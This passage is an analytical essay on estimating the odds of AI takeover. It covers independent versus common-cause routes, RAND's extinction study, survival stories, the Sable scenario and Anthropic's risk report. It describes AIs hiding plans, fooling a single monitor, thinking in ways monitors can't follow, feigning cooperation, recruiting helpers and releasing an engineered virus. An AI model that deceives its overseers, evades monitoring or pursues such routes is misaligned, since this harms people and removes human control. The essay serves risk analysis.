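Each of these conditions may have exceptions. If companies and governments gradually handed their work over to AI, the AIs might not need to hide anything, and an AI that ruled through people could have them maintain its hardware. A condition that only some routes need lowers the total probability but doesn't cap it at the probability that the condition holds. Suppose eight of the ten routes need the condition that holds half the time, and the other two are independent of it and of each other. The total is then 67%, compared with just under 50% when all ten need it. Two routes that don't need the condition therefore add more than any number of new routes that do.

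The AI's aims could also make all the routes fail together, since an AI that doesn't want to take over won't try any of them. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that wanting some power isn't the same as wanting it no matter what. A father needs money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. The AI may not want to take over, and anyone estimating the overall chance of a takeover should allow for that once, for the whole list, rather than separately for each route.

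### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND looked for shared requirements in a related problem, whether AI could kill every human being. The study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025, according to The Sociable. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

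They examined three methods:

| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
| Pandemic | Plausibly | A combination of pathogens might be lethal enough, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide | Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get enough of them made without anyone stopping it |

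The standard is extremely hard to meet. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need to do four things, whichever method it used, and that missing any one would make the attempt fail. It would have to adopt extinction as its goal and gain control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to hide what it was doing for long enough and persuade people to help it. And it would have to keep going without human support, because causing extinction would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

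The three methods therefore shouldn't count as three independent chances. Adding a fourth method that needed the same four things couldn't raise the total chance of success above the chance that an AI has all four.

The team inferred these requirements from three known methods, so the requirements might not apply to a method that nobody has thought of. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps by accident. Such an AI could combine methods, using one to kill the people who survived another.

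A bigger limitation is that extinction and takeover are different outcomes. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already gained control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and would be in no hurry. This is a good objection to using the study as evidence that a takeover would be hard. An AI could rule the world without reaching every isolated village or being able to manage on its own. But it would need control of important physical systems, and unless people gave it that control willingly, it would probably also need helpers and secrecy.

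### How engineers deal with shared failures

Engineers have known for decades that backups can fail together. Designers usually add redundancy to systems whose failure can kill people, such as railway signalling and fire protection in nuclear plants (Govardhan Rao, 2026), so that if one component breaks, another can take over. A common-cause failure disables several of these components at once.

Suppose a power plant has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail about one time in 925, nearly eleven times as often. A third generator with the same weakness would hardly help, since contaminated fuel alone disables everything one time in 1,000.

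The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accounts for failures with a shared cause in its risk assessments. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* traces the idea to a 1975 study of reactor safety, which said the shared cause could be "a common property, a common process, a common environment, or a common external event". Experience with commercial reactors has since shown that such failures account for a significant part of the time that safety systems are unavailable, so an analyst who treats the failures as independent may underestimate the risk.

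Nuclear plant operators often try to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a breakdown was an isolated event by testing the other components afterwards or pointing out that they contain different small parts. The NRC replies that this can miss the real cause, which may be an organisational problem such as poor maintenance. Similarly, showing that two routes to takeover use different techniques doesn't show that they are independent.

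In a nuclear plant, common causes make an accident more likely because they disable several defences at once. In an AI takeover, a common cause could help humans by blocking all of the AI's routes, or help the AI by disabling all of the humans' defences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making AI safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would give no more protection than using one.

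A single safeguard can make all the routes fail together or succeed together. If one monitoring system watches everything an AI does, every route fails while the system works, and every route can succeed once the AI learns to fool it. This is roughly what happens in the example of the weak and strong defences. The total chance of a takeover is lower than it would be with independent routes, but it depends heavily on that one system working.

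### When the common cause is the AI's own ability

Defenders of the argument from many routes can answer that the most important thing the routes share is the AI itself. An AI clever enough to hide from its developers is probably also good at acquiring computing power, recruiting people and designing robots. If it is far more capable than humans, it might open every route at once.

Dependence also affects the necessary conditions. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 24%. If they all depend on how capable the AI is, that chance could be as high as 70%. Dependence therefore makes it more likely that all the conditions hold, even though it makes it less likely that at least one route works. A sceptic who multiplies the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent makes the same mistake as someone who treats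 the routes as independent.

So the reply is a good one, but it leaves the number of routes with little to do. Here is how ten routes might look for AIs of different ability, assuming that the routes are independent once the ability is fixed:

| AI's ability compared with its opponents | Chance that each route works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly too weak | 1% | 10% |
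| Roughly matched | 20% | 89% |
| Far stronger | 90% | Nearly 100% |

If an AI is far stronger than we are, one route gives it a 90% chance of success, and nine more raise that only to nearly 100%. If it is too weak, it will probably fail even with ten routes. The outcome depends mostly on how strong the AI is, which we can't learn by listing more routes.

Someone who thinks the three rows are equally likely gives each route an average chance of 37%. Treating ten such routes as independent would put the chance of a takeover at 99%. Averaging the last column gives a lower figure, 66%, because the uncertainty about the AI's ability affects all the routes together.

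Anyone who says that a superintelligence would open all the routes is inferring its success from its capability. This is the argument from strength, and its problems apply here too. For example, the AI might have a blind spot like KataGo's, or its opponents might have too large a head start, and either could close many routes at once.

The number of routes matters most in the middle row, where the AI has a fair chance by each route but can't count on any of them. It also matters more if an AI's abilities are uneven. An AI might be brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at dealing with people, so its failure by one route would be weaker evidence about its chances by another. Sotala had such cases in mind when he wrote about AIs with only the abilities needed for a takeover. These cases best support an argument from many routes that doesn't depend on the argument from strength, but the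 AIs in them are less formidable than people usually imagine.

### One attempt or several

The 89% for ten independent routes is the chance that at least one would work if the AI tried it. The chance that the AI succeeds may be much lower, because it also has to choose a route that works.

| What the AI can do | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt, without knowing which routes are open | 20% |
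| Make one attempt, knowing which routes are open | 89% |
| Keep trying, with a 10% chance after each failure that people stop it for good | 69% |
| Keep trying, with a 50% chance after each failure that people stop it for good | 33% |

All these figures are illustrations. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

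An AI that can try only once and has to guess which route is open gains nothing from having ten routes instead of one, because whichever it picks has a 20% chance of working. An AI that knows which routes are open fails only if all ten are closed, and in that case it could wait.

An AI would probably be somewhere between these extremes. Suppose it judges each route separately and is right 80% of the time, whether the route is open or closed. Because closed routes are four times as common, half the routes it thinks are open are actually closed. If it tries a route that looks open, or any route if none does, it succeeds about 49% of the time. Planning several routes is therefore much more useful to an AI that can predict how they would turn out. This foresight is part of the AI's ability, so the 89% figure again depends on the argument from strength.

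When the AI can keep trying, it reaches the second attempt only if the first fails and nobody stops it for good. With a 10% chance of being stopped, the probability of this is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The total chance of success is:

P = 20% × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … + 0.72⁹) ≈ 69%

Even unlimited routes would raise this only to 71%. With a 50% chance of being stopped, the total stays at 33% however many routes there are. More routes help little if the AI is unlikely to survive long enough to try them.

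People who worry about takeover often point out that defenders must cover every route while an attacker needs only one. The argument is familiar from computer security, where an intruder can try thousands of passwords and lose almost nothing when a guess fails. The opposite slogan is that defenders need to catch an attacker only once. If a plan has 20 steps and each carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, the AI gets through all of them unnoticed only 36% of the time.

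Which slogan fits better depends on the consequences of failure. A failed break-in might look like the work of an ordinary criminal, so an AI could make many such attempts while preparing. An open bid for power would be much harder to repeat, because everyone would know about it. An AI might therefore have many chances to gain money or computing power but only one to use them against the world's governments.

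Catching an AI also helps only if someone can then stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) studies situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and suggests that comprehensive emergency plans could reduce the danger. Without such plans, people might discover a takeover attempt and still argue for weeks about who should shut the system down.

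Permanently stopping one AI may not be enough either, because another company's AI could try the following year. The first attempt might lead to better defences, but the later AI might also learn from the first one's mistakes. Slogans about attackers and defenders are usually about a single attacker, but humans would have to stop every AI that tried.

### Counting the ways humanity could survive

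The argument from many routes can also be turned around. If there are several ways for humanity to survive and any one would be enough, survival is disjunctive and disaster requires all of them to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
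- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare these stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. They estimate the probability of disaster by multiplying the stories' chances of failure, much as Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises. The table shows the results for people with different views. Each story's percentage is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

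| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

"Destroyed" here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, within the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived if AIs took over the government but left people largely free in their private lives, so some takeovers don't count as disasters in this table.

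They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each story faces serious difficulties. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still put the chance of surviving through alignment or oversight, if neither plateau happens, above 75% to keep the overall risk below 5%.

The survival stories may be no more independent than the routes to takeover. The method doesn't require them to be, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. But someone who writes 50% four times has probably judged each story separately, which is the multiple-stage fallacy.

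Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each story has a 20% chance of failing if it handles AI well and an 80% chance if it handles AI badly. Each story then has a 50% chance of failing overall, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the chance that all four fail is 21% instead of 6%. The common cause raises the chance of disaster here, whereas in the earlier example it lowered the chance of a takeover from 89% to 59%. People who count routes to takeover and people who count routes to survival both become overconfident if they ignore common causes.

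Grossi (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears.

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the different stories "structurally independent", but they admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. If AIs are in conflict with humanity over resources, for example, they will be harder to align and harder to control. It is also difficult to make any safety method extremely reliable, which is a problem for both stories.

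Success in one story can also prevent success in another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology hadn't stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a later AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If oversight had failed the first time, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

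Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends on repeated attempts. Even a very low risk adds up if people have to control many AI systems for thousands of years. With an independent 0.1% risk of disaster each year, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years is 63%. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to help make AI safer, but they also expect periods when new abilities develop faster than the safeguards.

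Common causes also matter over time. Suppose there is an even chance that people have found a lasting solution, which makes the yearly risk zero, and that otherwise the yearly risk is 0.2%. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster within 1,000 years falls to 43%, because a solution that works in one year keeps working in the others.

The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung says that it neglects futures with many superintelligent AIs, in which aligned AIs might keep the others in check, and that the method may therefore overestimate the risk. In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound. But they doubt that the overestimate is large, because they think the obvious stories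 are likely to cover most of the ways we could survive. Similarly, they say, if you know the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, it would be strange if he stayed away for some other reason.

Adding the fifth story raises the same problem as splitting one route into several. Giving it an independent 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk from 6% to 3%. But the story resembles oversight, especially if people already use trusted AIs to supervise other AIs, and it could fail for the same reasons. Cappelen and colleagues point out that misaligned AIs might fight instead of bargaining, or might be more capable than the aligned ones because making an AI safe had reduced its abilities.

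Vredenburgh questions whether one successful story is enough. She distinguishes sudden disasters from ones that build up gradually, like a financial crisis. Banks become more fragile over many years without anyone noticing, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings down the whole system. If governments, companies and armies became fragile in the same way by relying on AI, a technical plateau might stop AI from getting more powerful and still leave society close to collapse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because they call an AI extremely powerful if it can destroy humanity even slowly. That keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, since progress would have to stop before AI could do gradual damage on that scale.

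## Must someone who predicts a takeover be able to name a plan?

Someone who predicts an AI takeover and describes how it would happen gives critics details to dispute. A virologist might explain why the virus in the story wouldn't work, or a banker might point out that the bank would notice the missing money. Leaving out the details avoids these objections, but then it is hard to see what could prove the prediction wrong. It is particularly frustrating to argue with someone who tells a detailed story and then, when a critic finds a flaw in it, answers that a real superintelligence would have thought of something better.

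### Stories that are only examples

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps them improve it. The AI takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. It then plans in secret while pretending to be cooperative and acts openly once it is too strong to stop. Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence could probably come up with a better plan than any human.

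He draws his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt". But he limits it to a superintelligence that has no intellectual peers, in a world where people haven't arranged effective safety measures in advance. Critics can dispute both assumptions without knowing the plan.

They can also ask how strong Bostrom's AI is supposed to be. He gives it "superpowers" such as hacking and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that strong would succeed almost by definition, as would Yudkowsky and Soares's AI, which is smarter than humanity as a whole.

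Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells the story of an AI called Sable. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Sable is working on hard mathematics problems when it learns to think in a way its monitors can't follow. It ensures that the weaker version its developers release will share its aims. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity hands Sable enormous amounts of computing power, and it eventually has enough robots or other technology to do without people.

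In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story isn't a prediction. Each choice in the story may be plausible, but even a modest number of choices makes the whole path very unlikely. If a story depends on 20 choices and each has an 80% chance of being right, it has only about a 1% chance of coming true exactly as told. They sometimes offer several versions of an event to show that many paths lead to the same outcome.

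Other people have also treated the details as replaceable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the makers of a 40-minute video changed when they retold the story. They cut several plot points to save time and made Sable more like current AI systems.

Some details are harder to replace. Sable becomes dangerous because a new technique makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this an extra unjustified assumption. It turns a story about many competing AIs that improve over several years into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should spend more time defending such a jump if they think it is likely, and that it is unclear why they included it if they don't.

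This is a good criticism. The story would end the same way if the cancer virus were some other weapon. But without the sudden jump, Sable might have rivals nearly as capable, and Bostrom's conclusion wouldn't apply.

### Is the prediction unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the harshest version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They say that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, and nothing testable about earlier systems. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

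Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's goals, because developers trained the AIs to be friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could doubt anyone's friendly behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible.

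In the cookie example, nobody doubts that the coworker could poison the office, only that they want to. Most of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects to the premise that the AI would oppose us. That premise is separate from the arguments from strength and from many routes, which are about whether an AI could take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill us, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between these two stages is so sharp. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to go through a similar stage, in which the AIs can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, and people can learn from the failures.

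If they are right, the prediction is also more testable than they suggest, because we could see from AIs at that stage how well people can contain a capable opponent. But an AI clever enough to plan a takeover might not resist until it expected to win, so a quiet period would be weak evidence about who would win later. Adler notes that people who fail to control a superintelligence may not get another attempt, unlike engineers who fail to land a spacecraft and can pay to try again.

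Some readers of the essay objected that arguments about AI risk often have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. But logic can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises. We need evidence to tell whether a particular AI is far stronger than its opponents, or whether a struggle over the world is enough like chess.

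Critics can ask for too much evidence as well. Alexander complains that some people won't take a danger seriously without a precise mathematical model of when and why it will happen, yet worry about AI eroding social trust without one.

### When "intelligence" replaces an explanation

In a 2007 essay reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky criticised people who use "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. Saying that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime is useful because general relativity describes exactly how, but calling gravity an "arising phenomenon" explains nothing.

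In 2012, a critic of Yudkowsky's who wrote as XiXiDu used this argument against him. *The Futility of Intelligence* rewrites Yudkowsky's essay with "intelligence" in place of "emergence". It suggests deleting the word to see whether a sentence loses anything. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology", which is just as informative. Another test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic".

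Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied that "intelligent" is no emptier than "fast". If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, you learn that the reason wasn't a head start or a lack of effort by the other animals. Similarly, if a general won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win them through luck, larger numbers or better weapons.

In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, XiXiDu accepted that the word "intelligence" explains something, but argued that it is too vague for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. XiXiDu compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers used wherever they needed to solve a plot problem and consultants later replaced with something that sounded scientific. One reader thought this went too far. If you ask where your keys are and someone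 answers that they exist, that doesn't help you find them, but you do learn that nobody has destroyed them.

Another reader asked how anyone could tell an intelligent general from a lucky one. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row. One ordinary general in 16 would do that by chance. If you had thought him equally likely to be ordinary or a genius who always wins, you should now be about 94% sure he is a genius. But if only one general in a hundred is such a genius, the chance is only about 14%. The reader suggested that you would have to pit generals against each other repeatedly, as people do with chess and Go players.

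A confident prediction that Stockfish will win can be tested even if nobody can name its plan, because the contest can be repeated. If an amateur won three of the next ten games, anyone who had been sure of the engine would have to admit they were wrong.

The equivalent prediction about AI needs a measure of strength chosen before the contest. Otherwise, if an AI tried to take over and failed, a believer could say that it hadn't been a superintelligence. So XiXiDu's objection works against people who use "superintelligence" to mean "whatever would win", but not against people who first say how they would measure an AI's ability and then predict what an AI with that ability could do.

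Alexander also argued that a general kind of intelligence must exist, because a dog would be a terrible military commander, chess player and cook, however much it was trained. He expects greater intelligence to keep helping above the human level. The comparison with dogs is good evidence that a very large gap in intelligence matters in many areas, but it doesn't show how large the gap between people and a future AI will be.

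### What if nobody can think of a plan?

Many people who hear about AI takeover try to imagine how it could happen, find a problem with every idea, and conclude that it couldn't happen. How strongly their failure to find a workable plan supports that conclusion depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable plan exists. You then ask some people to look for one, and they find nothing. Assuming that they would never mistake a bad plan for a good one, you should change your estimate as follows:

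| Chance that they would find a workable plan if one existed | Your new estimate that one exists |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% |

An amateur who can't see how Stockfish could win from the opening position has little reason to conclude that it can't, because there are far too many possible games to check. But the same amateur can be certain that a lone king can't give checkmate, because there are few enough possibilities to check them all. One person's failure to think of a takeover plan is very weak evidence that none exists. A long search by specialists, like RAND's search for ways an AI could cause extinction, would be stronger evidence if it found no plan. Nobody knows how much stronger, because the specialists might all miss a plan that depends on something humans haven't discovered.

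Finding a workable plan would be much stronger evidence than failing to find one, since a single workable plan is enough to show that a takeover is possible. But a good story can include steps that wouldn't work, so someone has to check, for instance, whether a virus could cause a dozen cancers within a month and whether an AI could hide its thoughts from its monitors. Even if every step would work, the story shows only that a takeover could happen in that way, but not how often an AI would succeed.

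*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the 2025 book, shows how useful it is to have a specific claim to examine. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" well enough to design new life forms. The reviewer thinks this conflicts with the book's earlier argument that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail. If some systems are too complicated for any mind to predict, living things may be among them, and even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments to test its designs.

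The two claims can be consistent. Predicting what evolution will produce is a different task from designing an organism, because a designer can choose parts that behave predictably. But identifying those parts may well take experiments. Biologists can collect evidence on this now by measuring how often AI-designed molecules and cells work the first time.

The reviewer also mentions the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard and the codebreaker Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but ended up with no significant political power, because their ideas were useless without government resources. This is weaker evidence, since the scientists were on the same side as their governments and weren't trying to replace them. Their careers show little about what would happen if a much cleverer opponent wanted power.

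### What evidence would move each side?

People who disagree about takeover could make their views testable by saying in advance which results would change their minds. Some evidence could come from contests that resemble real strategy more than chess does, such as long war games or business simulations with several sides, hidden information and unequal resources. If AIs kept beating expert teams that started with three times the AIs' resources, even as the games became more complicated, people who think intelligence has little effect outside board games should reconsider. If the AIs' advantage shrank with each added realistic complication, people who rely on the comparison with Stockfish should become less confident.

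Like Barak and Edelman, Understanding AI's reviewer expects people to have AI help. The reviewer thinks the important question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months.

Researchers could test this by having the newest AI compete alone against experts who use an AI that is six months older. If the experts won about half the time, year after year, that would support the reviewer. If their share of wins fell from 40% to 10% over two years, it would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

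Settling the question requires knowing how fast AI is improving as well as the length of the delay, because the gap in ability depends on both. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports an estimate that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier. When AI improves twice as fast, a six-month delay leaves a rival twice as far behind in ability.

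Experts could also test a particular route in an exercise, with some playing the AI and others trying to stop it as companies, police and health officials. Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't be impressed if the defenders won. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they discuss making DNA laboratories screen orders and greatly improving internet security. They conclude that even a massive effort "probably wouldn't help much" against an adversary smarter than humans.

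Whether they should be impressed depends on why the route failed. If it failed because the virus was biologically impossible, the AI could choose another weapon. If it failed because investigators noticed the stolen computing power, the same kind of detection could block many other routes too.

The organisers would also need to know how good their experts are. They could mix in disguised versions of real plots that took investigators by surprise, and count how many the experts dismissed as unworkable. If the experts dismissed half of the plots that had worked, their judgment that an AI's plan would fail wouldn't be very reassuring.

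### Judging risk from ability

The most direct evidence is about whether an actual AI is strong enough to take over. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the danger from misalignment, which means that the company's models have aims their developers didn't intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Its other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether people could limit the harm.

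The claim about capabilities reverses the argument from strength. If an AI is too weak to carry out any serious plan in secret, you don't have to know which plan it would choose in order to doubt that it will take over. Evidence about ability can therefore count against a takeover prediction, at least for a particular AI at a particular time.

Such evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could examine Anthropic's reasoning but ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR says that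 its conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

A verdict of low risk that depends on an AI's limited ability can also go out of date quickly. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

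People who say that an AI is safe also have to account for plans that nobody has named. In its August report, Anthropic assesses specific pathways to harm, but also makes the general claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". A company that checks a list of pathways has to argue that it hasn't left out an important one, just as someone who predicts a takeover has to argue that an unknown plan would work. Limited ability is a more convincing reason to think an AI is safe because it also covers the pathways missing from the list. But one limitation stated in the report is that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

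### Possible, likely or nearly certain

Whether a person needs to name a plan depends on how strong their claim is. A plan is most useful for showing that a takeover is possible. One plan is enough if every step would work, even if an AI would choose a different one. Without a plan, someone would have to rely on more general evidence, such as the conquistadors' success with small forces, and critics could reasonably reply that an AI's situation is too different.

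Someone can show that a takeover is likely, given an AI that wants one, without naming a plan, and naming a plan isn't enough to show it. Chess players can predict a win without naming the winning plan because they have a record of past results. Even five wins in five comparable contests would be fair evidence that the side with the better strategist wins more than half the time, because a side with even odds would win all five only about 3% of the time. Without such a record, the best substitute is a set of named routes to takeover, with a probability for each and an estimate of how much they depend on one another. People who offer neither haven't shown that a takeover is likely, even if they are right.

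Near-certainty requires far more evidence, and naming plans is a poor way to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence that tried to kill us would succeed, without adding "probably". To support a 99% chance of success to a similar standard, the stronger side would have to win about 300 comparable contests without a loss. A list of plans can't replace that record, because one overlooked obstacle could defeat them all. The alternative is to show that the AI is so much stronger than everyone opposing it, including people with other AIs, that no obstacle they could create would matter. That would require measurements of the AI and its opponents, which a more detailed version of the Sable story wouldn't provide.
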